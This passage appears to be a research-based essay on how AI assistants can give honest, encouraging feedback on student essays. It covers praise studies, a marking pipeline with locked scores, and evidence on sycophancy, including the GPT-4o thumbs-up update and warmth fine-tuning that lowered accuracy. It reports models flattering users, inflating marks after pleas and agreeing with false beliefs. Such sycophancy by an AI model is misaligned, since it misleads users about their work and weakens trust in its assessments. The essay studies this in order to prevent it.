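Some evidence supports the feedback sandwich. In *Sandwich feedback*, Prochazka, Ovcari and Durinik (2020) gave 91 university students 12 mathematics problems. A computer then described one group's mistakes, described another group's mistakes between two positive statements, and gave a third group no feedback. The students had up to ten minutes to prepare for a second set of problems. Those who got the sandwich spent longer preparing and solved more problems than either other group.

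The positive statements Prochazka and colleagues used were general and unrelated to the student's performance, which counts against the view that only earned praise works. If the statements didn't need to describe the work to be effective, the assistant may not need to praise the work either. A sentence that welcomes the student or acknowledges their weekend might work as well, though Prochazka and colleagues didn't test one. They also note that they can't tell whether the order mattered or just the presence of something positive.

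Other results give less support to the feedback sandwich. One experiment varied the order of praise and criticism and found that putting the criticism in the middle wasn't the most effective arrangement. The newsletter Voohy on Leadership describes a study in which feedback sandwiches didn't predict any measure of performance, although students may have found them helpful. The researchers suggested that compliments dilute the criticism. Dilution may matter less to mathematics students, who can see for themselves which answers were wrong, than to someone getting feedback on an essay.

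The World Economic Forum's *Adam Grant's 4 steps to making criticism constructive* (2016) describes a good test for this kind of praise from the organisational psychologist Roger Schwarz. A manager imagines telling an employee the plan for their meeting, which is to start with praise so that the employee relaxes, move on to the criticism that is the real reason for the meeting, and finish with more praise so that the employee doesn't leave angry. The plan sounds ridiculous when said aloud. An assistant's encouragement should still sound reasonable when the assistant explains why it gave it. "I mention your opening sentence because you should keep it when you rewrite" passes this test because the student gains something from knowing the reason, but "I called the essay passionate so that you wouldn't mind the 4" fails it.

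### Praise for talent, effort and "incredibly beautiful" drawings

In the best-known experiments on kinds of praise, by Mueller and Dweck (1998), children of about ten solved some puzzles and heard that they had done very well. Some also heard that they must be smart, and others that they must have worked hard. They all then struggled with a much harder set. Afterwards, the children praised for being smart enjoyed the puzzles less and did worse on a final set that was no harder than the first. Hattie and Timperley add that praise for ability made children care more about performing well than about learning. Children praised for effort coped better with the failure.

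Many schools have adopted the practice of praising effort instead of talent, but praising talent may do little harm, or the harm may depend on the culture and setting. Li and Bates (2019) tested the effect again with more than 600 Chinese children and found little or no sign that praise for intelligence harmed their performance. Even so, one weak essay gives an assistant no grounds for telling a user "You're a gifted writer."

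Brummelman and colleagues (2014) studied how inflated praise affects children. At a science museum, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting. They then received either no praise or a note, supposedly from a professional painter, calling their drawing "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful". Next they chose what to draw from a set of easy and difficult pictures. Among children with low self-esteem, those who had read "incredibly beautiful" chose fewer difficult pictures than those who had read "beautiful". Among children with high self-esteem, they chose more. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that inflated praise sets a standard that children with low self-esteem fear they can't meet again. They also found that adults were more inclined to give inflated praise to children with low self-esteem.

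An assistant could easily repeat that mistake, because a student who sounds fragile invites stronger praise. But the experiment doesn't show that accurate praise is safer. Each child got a randomly chosen note, whatever the drawing looked like, so "beautiful" may have been as false as "incredibly beautiful". The experiment also measured only one choice, a few minutes later, in children younger than most people who use assistants to write essays.

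Hattie and Timperley describe experiments by Meyer in which older students took praise after a success to mean that the teacher thought they had little ability, and criticism after a failure to mean that the teacher thought they were able but hadn't tried. Younger children drew the opposite conclusions. A seventeen-year-old who hears that their grammar is excellent, when everything else is wrong, might reasonably suspect that the assistant was struggling to find something nice to say.

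Henderlong and Lepper tried to bring such results together in their 2002 review. As Vennemeyer and colleagues summarise it, the effect of praise depends on five things:

- whether the person thinks it is sincere, which is less likely when it goes beyond what they did
- what it leads them to see as the cause of their success, such as talent or effort
- whether it leaves them feeling free or manipulated
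- what standards and expectations it conveys
- the culture they live in

Praise for a weak essay easily fails the first condition. It can also fail the one about standards, because enthusiasm over an easy achievement implies that nobody expected more. Specific praise for what the student did well avoids both problems, though this essay has little to praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that people don't usually suspect AI systems of praising them for strategic reasons. This would make an assistant's flattery more effective than a manager's, and so more likely to mislead.

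### High standards and a stated belief

Some psychologists think a critic can be completely honest and still encourage a student without praising the work. They recommend "wise feedback", in which the critic says that the criticism reflects high standards and that they believe the student can meet them. If this works, an assistant may not need a separate coach to encourage the student after a marker has criticized the work.

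Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) compared ways of giving criticism to Black and White university students. Each student wrote a letter praising a favourite teacher and later received criticism of it from a reviewer who appeared to be White. When the criticism came alone, Black students rated the reviewer as more biased than White students did, and were less motivated to revise the letter. When the reviewer also mentioned high standards and said that the student could reach them, Black students responded as positively as White students. This worked better than softening the criticism with praise for the letter. In a second experiment, mentioning high standards without the assurance was less effective.

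Praise is meant to make criticism bearable by offsetting it, whereas wise feedback changes how the student interprets the criticism. A Black student who gets a page of corrections from a White reviewer has to guess whether the reviewer is prejudiced or just demanding, and wise feedback gives the student a reason to think the reviewer is demanding. Inflated praise instead suggests that the reviewer expected little. That makes it look even worse that language models in *Marked Pedagogies* gave students described as Black more praise and less criticism.

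Cohen, Steele and Ross mostly measured what students said they felt, while Yeager and colleagues (2014) looked at what students did. In their first experiment, 44 American seventh-graders wrote essays about a personal hero, and their teachers wrote many critical comments on the drafts, as usual. Each draft came back with one of two notes, assigned at random. One said that the comments were there to give the student feedback, and the other explained them by saying "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The teachers didn't know which student got which note.

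The students could choose whether to revise. Among Black students, 17% revised after the neutral note and 72% after the wise one. Among White students, the figures were 62% and 87%. In a second experiment, every student had to revise, and the wise note led to better final drafts, again mainly among Black students. The effects were strongest for Black students who mistrusted their school.

These results are extraordinary for one sentence, and a designer should expect smaller effects, because large effects in small studies usually shrink when the studies are repeated with more people. Each percentage comes from roughly a dozen students, so two or three different decisions would have changed it considerably. The second experiment supports the first, but it was also small and came from the same team.

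It is also unclear how much the effect depends on who is speaking. The students knew their teachers and would see them again the next day, and the note addressed a specific doubt about what those teachers thought of them. A student may have no such doubt about an assistant, so the same note from an assistant may help less. Students may also ignore the note because they doubt that an assistant has expectations of anyone.

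### When an assistant can say "I know you can"

When an assistant has read one weak essay by a student, "I know that you can reach them" is probably false, because the assistant knows what is wrong with the essay but very little about the student. Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model knows or believes anything. A designer can avoid that question by having the assistant state the evidence instead of a belief.

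Some encouragement can come from the essay itself. The student can fix its faults by choosing one claim and defending it throughout, and by looking up what happened to traffic and shops in towns that closed their centres. The grammar shows that they can already write correct sentences. So "Both of these problems are fixable, and the evidence is worth the most marks" is a true claim about the work. It also does part of what the wise note did by presenting the criticism as a way to reach a standard the student can meet.

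Earlier drafts are better evidence about the student. If the student once raised an evidence mark from 1 to 3 by adding two sources, the assistant can remind them of it. Using earlier drafts would suit the coach but not the marker, because Liang and colleagues showed that notes about a user can distort a model's judgement.

Records of other students could also help, but they are easy to misuse. Suppose 100 students earned 4 on their first drafts, 60 of them revised, and 45 of the 60 reached 7. The assistant could truthfully say that three in four students who revised a draft like this reached 7. But those who revised may have been more able or had more time, so a student about to give up might have a lower chance. Any real records would have the same problem. It is safer to say "Many students who revise a draft like this reach 7" than to give a percentage that sounds like a personal forecast.

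The teachers in Yeager and colleagues' experiments could honestly give every student the same note, because nearly any seventh-grader can improve an essay about a hero with some help. An assistant sees a wider range of work. If someone brings it a business plan for a product that nobody wants, more effort won't fix the plan, and telling them that they can meet the standard would be flattery. Wise feedback is honest only when the standard is within reach, so the assistant needs grounds for giving it each time.

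An assistant doesn't need to claim high standards of its own. If it marked the essay against the teacher's rubric without relaxing the criteria, it can say so.

### The case for leaving praise out

The assistant might do better without praise if specific criticism and a reachable next step can keep people going. Most of the research on learning suggests this. Praise has an average effect size of about 0.1, while the effect of information about the task is several times as large. Lipnevich and Smith also cite experiments by Baumeister and colleagues (1990), in which praise improved performance on a task that needed only effort but worsened it on one that needed skill, as writing an argument does, perhaps because praise made people self-conscious.

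Undeserved praise has other harmful effects. Hattie and Timperley report that people who succeed without knowing why become less sure that they can do it again. Some then handicap themselves, for instance by not preparing, so that they have an excuse if they fail. Leaving praise out also means the designer does not need to check it.

Still, nearly all of this research measured how well people did on a task set by an experimenter or teacher. Unlike school pupils, the student with the essay can abandon the work. Hattie and Timperley cite evidence that positive feedback makes people more likely to persist with an activity or return to it. They also cite experiments by Van-Dijk and Kluger in which positive feedback, compared with negative feedback, raised motivation for things people wanted to do and lowered it for things they had to do. The essay fits both descriptions, since a teacher set it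 and the student loves it.

People like praise. In a 1985 survey of adolescents, only 10% preferred teachers to say nothing in response to good work. Hattie and Timperley warn against confusing what people like with what helps them, but an assistant can't help people who stop using it.

On balance, a designer has good reason to drop praise for talent and general praise for the essay. Praise for a particular feature is worth keeping when it is true and tells the student what to preserve. The main evidence for keeping vaguer compliments is that they helped a little when they accompanied a grade in Lipnevich and Smith's experiment and when they surrounded corrections in Prochazka and colleagues' experiment. A useful experiment would test whether validation or a fixable next step has the same effect.

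### Sentences for the 4-out-of-10 essay

| Sentence | What it claims | Is it true? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a gifted writer." | The student has unusual talent | Nobody can tell from one weak essay | Made children cope worse with failure in Mueller and Dweck's experiments, but Li and Bates found little or no harm |
| "This is an incredibly persuasive essay." | The argument is excellent | No | Inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to avoid difficult drawings; it also hides the need to revise |
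| "You've made a good start." | The draft is fairly good | Doubtful at 4 out of 10 | Similar praise slightly improved revisions when students also saw a grade, and didn't when they saw none, in Lipnevich and Smith's experiment |
| "Your grammar earns full marks, so leave it alone." | One part of the essay meets the rubric | Yes | Tells the student what to keep; an older student may find it faint praise if it comes alone |
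| "You worked hard on this." | The student put in effort | Yes, if the student's account is right | Effort praise helped children after a failure in Mueller and Dweck's experiments; the replications give less reason to expect much |
| "It makes sense to be attached to it after a whole weekend." | The feeling is understandable | Yes | Untested in these experiments, but it leaves the mark alone |
| "It earns 4 out of 10." | How the essay compares with the rubric | Yes | May draw attention away from the comments, especially on a draft; this may matter less when the mark comes from a computer |
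| "Your only evidence is one traffic jam. Find figures from a town that has closed its centre to cars." | What is missing and how to fix it | Yes | Detailed, informative feedback had the largest effects in Wisniewski and colleagues' analysis |
| "I have high expectations and I know you can meet them." | The speaker has grounds for confidence in this student | Not from an assistant that has seen one essay | Greatly increased revision when teachers wrote it, in small experiments |
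| "Both problems are fixable, and I can help you look for evidence now." | The standard is within reach and help is available | Yes | An honest relative of wise feedback, but untested in this form |

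## Fixing the assessment before writing the message

A designer can keep a student's hopes from affecting the mark by using one call to a language model to mark the essay and another to write the reply. The steps are:

1. Take authorship, feelings and hopes out of the request.
2. Score the work against a rubric, with a quotation to support each score.
3. Lock the score.
4. Pass the score and the reasons to another model call, which writes to the student.
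5. Show the message, without the essay, to a reader who guesses the score.
6. Rewrite the message if the guess is too far from the locked score.

Several real systems do some of this, though none of the ones below does all of it.

### Taking the feelings out of the request

The safest choice is to send the marker only the essay and the rubric, in a new session with memory switched off. The note about the weekend goes to the model call that writes the reply. In an ordinary chat the essay and the note arrive together, so another call may have to separate them, and it can do this badly. If it rewrites the request as "The student is proud of this essay, please mark it", the marker's input still includes how the student feels.

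*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how the wording of a request affects sycophancy. The researchers took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. Some statements just made or denied the claim, while others began with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two of those models rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Questions led to almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements scored higher by 24% of the scale's range, and they became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain.

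The researchers then tried to reduce the sycophancy. The table compares each method with a model that repeated the statement and answered it.

| Method | Odds of a more sycophantic reply, relative to no method |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
| Having the model turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 0.38 |
| Having a separate model write the question and pass it on | 0.19 |

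These odds come from the published coefficients (1.13 with no method, then 0.51, 0.16 and −0.55), which are on a logarithmic scale. Both kinds of rewriting worked better than the direct instruction. The separate model probably helped more because the model that answered never received the original statement. The web summary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* recommends that developers add a rephrasing instruction to the system prompt, which costs less than using a separate model but is also less effective.

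Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A designer therefore has to remove the hope itself, not just disguise whose it is.

The experiments used invented, single-message conversations about questions with no clear answer, and none involved marking submitted work. They are good evidence that rewriting a request can help, but the size of the effect may differ for essays. For this student, the rewritten request could be "How many points does this essay earn under each heading of the rubric?"

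### Marking with quoted evidence

The marker should score each heading separately and copy out the words that justify the score, so that somebody can check its reasons. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, recommend giving credit only when the model can identify the part of the answer that earned it. For the essay about cars, the record might look like this, with invented quotations:

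| Heading | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1 of 4 | "Last Tuesday the jam lasted forty minutes"; no other source |
| Argument | 1 of 3 | "Ban every car from the centre", but later "residents should still drive in" |
| Organisation | 1 of 2 | The essay returns to the traffic jam in three different paragraphs |
| Grammar | 1 of 1 | No errors that affect the meaning |

Models can invent quotations, but ordinary code can check whether a quotation appears in the essay. It can't check whether the quotation supports the score, so a person should still inspect a sample. Missing evidence is harder to quote, so in those cases the marker should say what it looked for and didn't find.

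Giving the model essays that people have already scored also helps. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026), GPT-5.1 scored 450 argumentative essays by American school students on a scale from 1 to 6. With only the rubric, its agreement with human markers was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Adding just twelve scored essays, two for each level, raised it to 0.72.

### How a strict instruction can backfire

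Telling a marker to be strict is a risky way to correct inflated marks. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* found that such an instruction ruined the marking of 14 of the 17 open models it tested. The damage came from two sentences in the instruction. One told models to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete or faulty work, and the other told them never to give partial credit for code that didn't run correctly.

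Two of the models gave an average mark of 0.00. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The commercial models did better, but they also became less accurate. For example, GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points out of 35.

The researchers ruled out tone as the cause by changing parts of the instruction, which began by telling the model that it was a "HARSH teaching assistant". When they replaced "HARSH" with "FAIR" but kept the two sentences, Mistral-Small-24B's grades were still off by about 25 points on average. When they kept "HARSH" but removed the two sentences, the error of each of the three models they tested changed by less than two points. Either sentence alone could make grading much worse, and forbidding partial credit made two of the three models stop grading.

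The essay about cars shows why such a rule is dangerous. Three of the four points it deserves are partial credit for evidence, argument and organisation. The original mark was four points too high, but a marker that followed the rule literally would keep only the point for grammar and give the essay 1 out of 10, which is three points too low.

Some models also gave marks that contradicted their written reasons. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the reasons listed partial credit for 20% and 43% of the submissions marked 0. Having code add up the scores for each heading would catch many of these contradictions.

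On another exam, taken by 1,038 machine-learning students, the same instruction made ten models worse and seven better. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, and marking more harshly offset some of this. A strict instruction can therefore appear to work on one set of essays but make the marks worse on another.

Sapkota and Murshed saw a milder version of the problem when they compared a strict marking policy with one that gave credit for valid but imperfectly expressed ideas. All six model set-ups they tested came closer to the human marks under the generous policy. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with students' total marks fell from 0.58 to 0.34, so it may have become worse at telling strong students from weak ones. With only 28 students, that drop could be due to chance.

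It is safer to correct the marking by adding examples and defining what earns each point. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* also reports that fine-tuning five small models on about 3,900 human-graded answers nearly removed the effect of harsh instructions.

### Locking the score

Once code has added up the marks for the headings, it should store the total of 4 where the call that writes the reply can read it but not change it. Otherwise the student can still change the mark by pleading. Suppose the designer gives the same marker the student's message "Please don't tell me it's bad, I worked on it all weekend", and the mark rises to 5.5, an assessment shift of 1.5 points. An assistant that marks and replies in a single conversation might give the student that 5.5, but the stored mark would stay at 4.

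*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an exam with a similar safeguard. One model asks programming students written questions about code they have submitted. A code reviewer judges the code without seeing the exam, and a grader marks the exam without direct access to the code. A fixed formula then combines the marks, weighting the exam at 75% and the code at 25%. The researchers separated the evidence because they expected clean code to inflate the exam mark and a fluent explanation to inflate the code mark.

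Among 216 students on an operating systems course, the code and exam marks were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07), while the exam mark had a correlation of 0.42 with students' average degree grades. This is consistent with neither mark influencing the other. But students were allowed to use AI to write the code, which could also explain why its quality was so weakly related to their understanding. The separation was also incomplete, since the grader received lines of code that the examiner had quoted and the scores the examiner had given after reading the code.

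Another exam tool, from November 2026, has a hidden evaluator that steers a visible interviewer (Challen and Zilles, 2026, *Scalable Conversational Assessment*). The evaluator has the rubric and reference answers, tracks the student's progress and tells the interviewer what to ask next. The interviewer has only the conversation and this guidance. Challen and Zilles separate the two roles because a single agent that has to hold a natural conversation and track a rubric tends to do neither well, and because an interviewer that doesn't have the answers can't leak them.

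The tool was tested on 11 simulated students, including one who tried to manipulate the grader psychologically. The students discussed an invented scientific procedure, so that the models playing weak students couldn't draw on real knowledge. After revisions, all 11 got the intended grade.

The results with real students were less reassuring. Eleven students on a small course made 41 attempts, and the evaluator gave its top grade to 20 of the 40 it graded. A different model that reread the finished conversations gave the top grade to only two. When the evaluator's own model reread them, it also agreed with the original grades only about a third of the time. The leniency therefore seems to have come from grading during the conversation. The evaluator sometimes gave students too much credit for points the interviewer's questions had drawn out of them.

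Challen and Zilles later added a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered nothing. The evaluator used some of the reference answer's terms in its guidance, then gave the student the top grade for the resulting answers. A fresh reading of the whole conversation gave a grade two levels lower. They now plan to use the live grades only to steer the conversation and to take the final grade from a separate reading at the end. An assistant that helps with an essay should also assess the finished draft separately, rather than rely on an impression it formed while helping.

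A locked mark can still be wrong, so if the student replies that the marker missed a survey in the fourth paragraph, the assistant should reopen the marking. It can ask a new marker, "Does the fourth paragraph contain evidence for the claim?", without mentioning that the student is upset. The mark should change only because of something in the essay, and it should be able to fall as well as rise.

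### Writing to the student

The call that writes the reply needs the locked score, the reasons and the student's note. *FeedEval* (2026), a study of essay feedback, gave GPT-5.1 either a human score with the matching rubric description, the score alone, or the whole rubric without a score. A model that gets only the rubric has to assess the essay again, which would defeat the purpose of locking the score, and one that gets only the score has to work out the reasons for itself. It is better to supply the score and the reasons, along with the marker's quotations.

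Sapkota and Murshed propose separate views for the instructor and the student. The instructor would see detailed reasons, evidence, the model's confidence, alternative scores and warnings about doubtful cases. The student would see a shorter, constructive message focused on learning. This seems sensible, because a student doesn't need to see every doubt about half a point. But the shorter view could easily leave out the faults that matter most, and Sapkota and Murshed haven't tested whether it does. A person using an assistant privately has no instructor to catch such omissions, so the assistant should let them open the full record.

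*ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a tutoring system, used to teach a graduate course on quantum computing, that separates grading from explanation. A grader's only job is to pass or fail each exercise and give reasons. When a student asks for help, three agents examine the lecture video, the code and the concepts, and a Synthesizer turns their reports into a reply of one to four sentences. The reply confirms what the student got right, identifies what is wrong and ends with one thing to do next. This is also a good format for the reply about the essay.

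ITAS also has a feedback agent, but it writes to the instructor. In one case, it explained that two submissions had failed for different reasons. One student had used the wrong variable name, and the other didn't know which operation the code needed. The grades alone wouldn't have shown this difference. ITAS separates grading, helping students and informing the instructor, although the Synthesizer doesn't work from a locked score.

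### Guessing the score from the message

Even with a locked score of 4, the message can give the wrong impression. Suppose the first draft reads:

"You've picked a topic people care about, and the traffic jam makes it vivid. You could make the essay even stronger by adding another source and checking that your argument stays consistent. You're well on your way!"

A reader who hasn't seen the essay guesses a score of 6, so the reading gap is 2 points. If the writing call had started from the unlocked score of 5.5 and produced an equally flattering message, the reader might have guessed 7.5.

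*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check to evaluate feedback on students' proofs. A model reads the question, the marking criteria and the feedback, but not the proof, and infers a grade from 0 to 5. The researchers tried five models as readers, most of them small, and judged each feedback system by its worst result. They reasoned that good feedback should still make sense to a struggling student.

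For the best system, the inferred grades correlated at 0.57 or higher with the human grades, whichever model was the reader, while two human markers' grades correlated at 0.49 with each other. But a system built on GPT-5 scored 0.55 with one reader and only 0.04 with another, so testing a message on a single reader could badly mislead a designer. Small changes in wording also affected the inferred grades. The reader inferred lower grades when human feedback said that a student "correctly identifies" something than when it said the student "proves" it, and one grade moved from 0 to 5.

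A correlation can't show whether a message is too flattering, because it could be perfect even if every inferred grade were two points too high. A designer therefore has to look at the reading gap, and should check the model readers against some human readers.

The message also has to fit the essay it responds to. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge chose the correct feedback for a student's work 95.9% of the time from two candidates and 89.6% of the time from five. This test is useful for catching vague feedback, but it wouldn't catch flattery, since a judge could easily match the draft above to its essay by the mention of the traffic jam.

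The designer also needs a limit for the reading gap. The human markers of the computer-vision exam differed by about three quarters of a point on a ten-point scale, so it makes little sense to demand much better than that from a reader who hasn't seen the essay. With a limit of 0.75, the first draft fails. The writing call gets the size of the gap and the sentences that probably caused it, and tries again:

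"This draft earns 4 out of 10. Your claim changes halfway through, from banning every car to letting residents drive in, and one traffic jam can't show what a ban would do. Your grammar earned full marks. It makes sense to be attached to the essay after spending a whole weekend on it, and both problems are fixable. A good first step would be to find figures from a town that has closed its centre to cars."

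With the number hidden, the reader now guesses 4.5, and the message passes.

| Stage | Illustrative score |
|---|---|
| Locked score, from the essay and rubric alone | 4 |
| Score from the same marker after the student's plea | 5.5 |
| Reader's guess from the first draft | 6 |
| Reader's guess from the rewritten message | 4.5 |

The limit should apply in both directions, or the rewriting may make every message gloomier. Giving the writing call many attempts may produce wording that suits one particular reader but still misleads people. Two or three attempts with different readers are probably enough. If every attempt fails, the assistant can send the score, the reasons and a next step in plain words.

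### Pipelines compared with a single model

A pipeline costs more and takes longer than a single call, so it should produce better results to be worth using. Idowu and Almasoud compared the two for marking essays. In their pipeline, three agents separately judged an essay's content, structure and language, and a fourth decided the final score. With scored examples, the pipeline matched the human score on 57% of essays, compared with 54% for a single model. That difference could be due to chance, and the pipeline needed four calls instead of one.

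The pipeline did better than the single model on weak essays. Of the 30 essays that people had given the lowest score, it marked 22 correctly and the single model marked 14. The single model was slightly better on essays in the middle of the scale, and both usually failed to recognise the strongest ones. The pipeline's advantage on weak essays could help an assistant that tends to overpraise them. But the pipeline also had a rule that a 1 from any of its three agents made the final score 1. Idowu and Almasoud think this rule explains the improvement, in which case a single model with the same rule might do just as well.

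Gohr and colleagues compared ways of writing feedback, including a workflow that first wrote a marking scheme for the question and then used it to write the feedback. With GPT-4.1, this workflow reached a worst-case correlation of 0.57, the highest they found, while a single prompt reached at most 0.49. With GPT-4o, the single prompt did slightly better, at 0.52 compared with 0.49. They had only 65 solutions, so these differences are too small to show which method is better.

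Dubois and colleagues have the clearest evidence for separation, since a separate rewriting model reduced sycophancy more than a single model that did both jobs. Neither Challen and Zilles nor Sarne and colleagues compared their exams with a single-model version. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides didn't make that comparison for ITAS either, and only five students used the system. They had abandoned an earlier single-agent prototype because it skipped lesson steps and called the wrong tools, but they had run it only in simulations.

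A designer therefore has good reason not to tell the marker how the student feels, but much less evidence for adding more agents beyond that. One marker with a clear rubric and scored examples may be enough.

### Context the marker needs

Removing context can also make a mark wrong. When Gohr and colleagues ran their tool on model solutions from the course, most of the problems it flagged came from missing context, such as whether students could rely on a result they had already proved. Similarly, a marker that isn't told about an essay's 300-word limit might criticize the essay for leaving things out.

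A designer can keep facts that change what the work is supposed to do and remove those that only show what the user hopes to hear. For example, the marker should see "The limit was 300 words" but not "I really need a good grade."

A beginner's level is harder to classify, because it can be a plea or a reason to use a different standard. If the student is eleven and the rubric is for seventeen-year-olds, the 4 may be accurate but not very useful. The same essay might earn 7 on a rubric for eleven-year-olds. The assistant should use the student's age to choose the rubric before marking, and say in the message which rubric it used, so that it doesn't lower the standard without telling anyone. When a teacher has set the rubric, the student's level shouldn't change it. A model also shouldn't guess someone's level from their name or background, because *Marked Pedagogies* found that such details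 affect feedback.

A student's level can shape the help without affecting the mark. In *PsyScore* (2026), three models draft feedback on an essay, and another combines the drafts and adjusts the guidance to the writer's estimated ability. In a similar system, a beginner whose essay earned 4 might get a single task and an example, while a more experienced writer might get only a question about the evidence.

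Authorship also matters if the purpose is to find out what a student can do alone. Sarne and colleagues' system checks authorship separately and flags doubtful cases to staff, but leaves it out of the grade. One student's code showed strong signs of being machine-written, but the student explained it well and scored 92 in the exam.

An assistant may also need to respond to a student's feelings before giving a mark. If a student in that exam writes that they are panicking or can't continue, the system stops without giving a grade and alerts a teaching assistant. Ordinary frustration doesn't stop the exam, and no student triggered the rule during the course. An assistant marking an essay could do something similar. The marker wouldn't see the student's distress, but the writing call would respond to it first and hold back the score until the student asks for it.

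## Training a warm model whose assessments stay accurate

Locking the score stops a student's feelings from affecting the mark, but a model still has to write the message. Most people also show their work to an assistant in an ordinary chat, where a single model reads the essay, judges it and replies. Whether that model tells the student 4 or 8 depends largely on how the developer trained it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

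OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document was reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care means attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. Care in this sense gives an assistant no reason to inflate the essay's mark, because the student can't rely on an 8 that the teacher won't give.

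In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new document also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. A student who wants praise on Sunday night might, on reflection, prefer to learn about the missing evidence before the teacher notices it.

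OpenAI was more specific about feedback in the early 2025 version of its Model Spec, where it wanted models to act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. The default style in that version was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. So OpenAI has wanted both warmth and honest criticism for some time.

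Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasising character and virtue more, while OpenAI relies more on rules. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people, tell even white lies, or create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put it kindly, as long as it doesn't become "dishonestly diplomatic". The reply that correctly gave the essay a 4 but buried it among compliments would fail that standard.

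A written standard doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. When OpenAI tested how well its models comply with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover the whole document, so a model could score well and still flatter people about their essays.

### How users' approval distorted GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, about two months after publishing guidance that its assistant should not be "a sponge that doles out praise", OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users were soon sharing examples of absurd flattery, including enthusiastic praise for a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

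OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a reward based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, along with several other changes. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

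A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading a reply. The student who gets an 8 from the assistant may click it on Sunday and learn the real mark on Friday, by which time the click is already in the training data. Users also tend to rate a more objective assistant lower, so a developer that trains on ratings alone may be training the model to flatter. But OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs-up data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the damage that data caused.

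Withdrawing one update didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quoted in 2026, found that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was generally lower on other subjects. Flattering answers on these two subjects are hard to prove wrong, as they are with a persuasive essay.

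### What happened when researchers made models warmer

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to change only warmth. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions not to change the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself.

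The researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions, all of which had clear answers. Every model became less accurate.

| Test | Increase in wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Resisting conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests, so 7.43 is the better guide to an ordinary question.

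Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences about the user's feelings, relationship with the model or reasons for asking. When the user sounded sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points, or 12.1 if they also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user who is "feeling down about everything lately" says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and then agrees.

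A warm model may therefore be most likely to give a false answer when a student is miserable about an essay, which is also when kindness matters most.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. The warm replies were shorter, but the increase was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

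As the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and neutral style and trained three of the models on these "cold" versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. If training on these conversations raised error rates regardless of style, the cold models should have got worse too.

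The rewriting may have changed more than the style. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, but if GPT-4o softened even a few corrections, the content of the replies, rather than their tone, may have taught the models to correct people less. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may differ in more than warmth.

### Was it the warmth or the training data?

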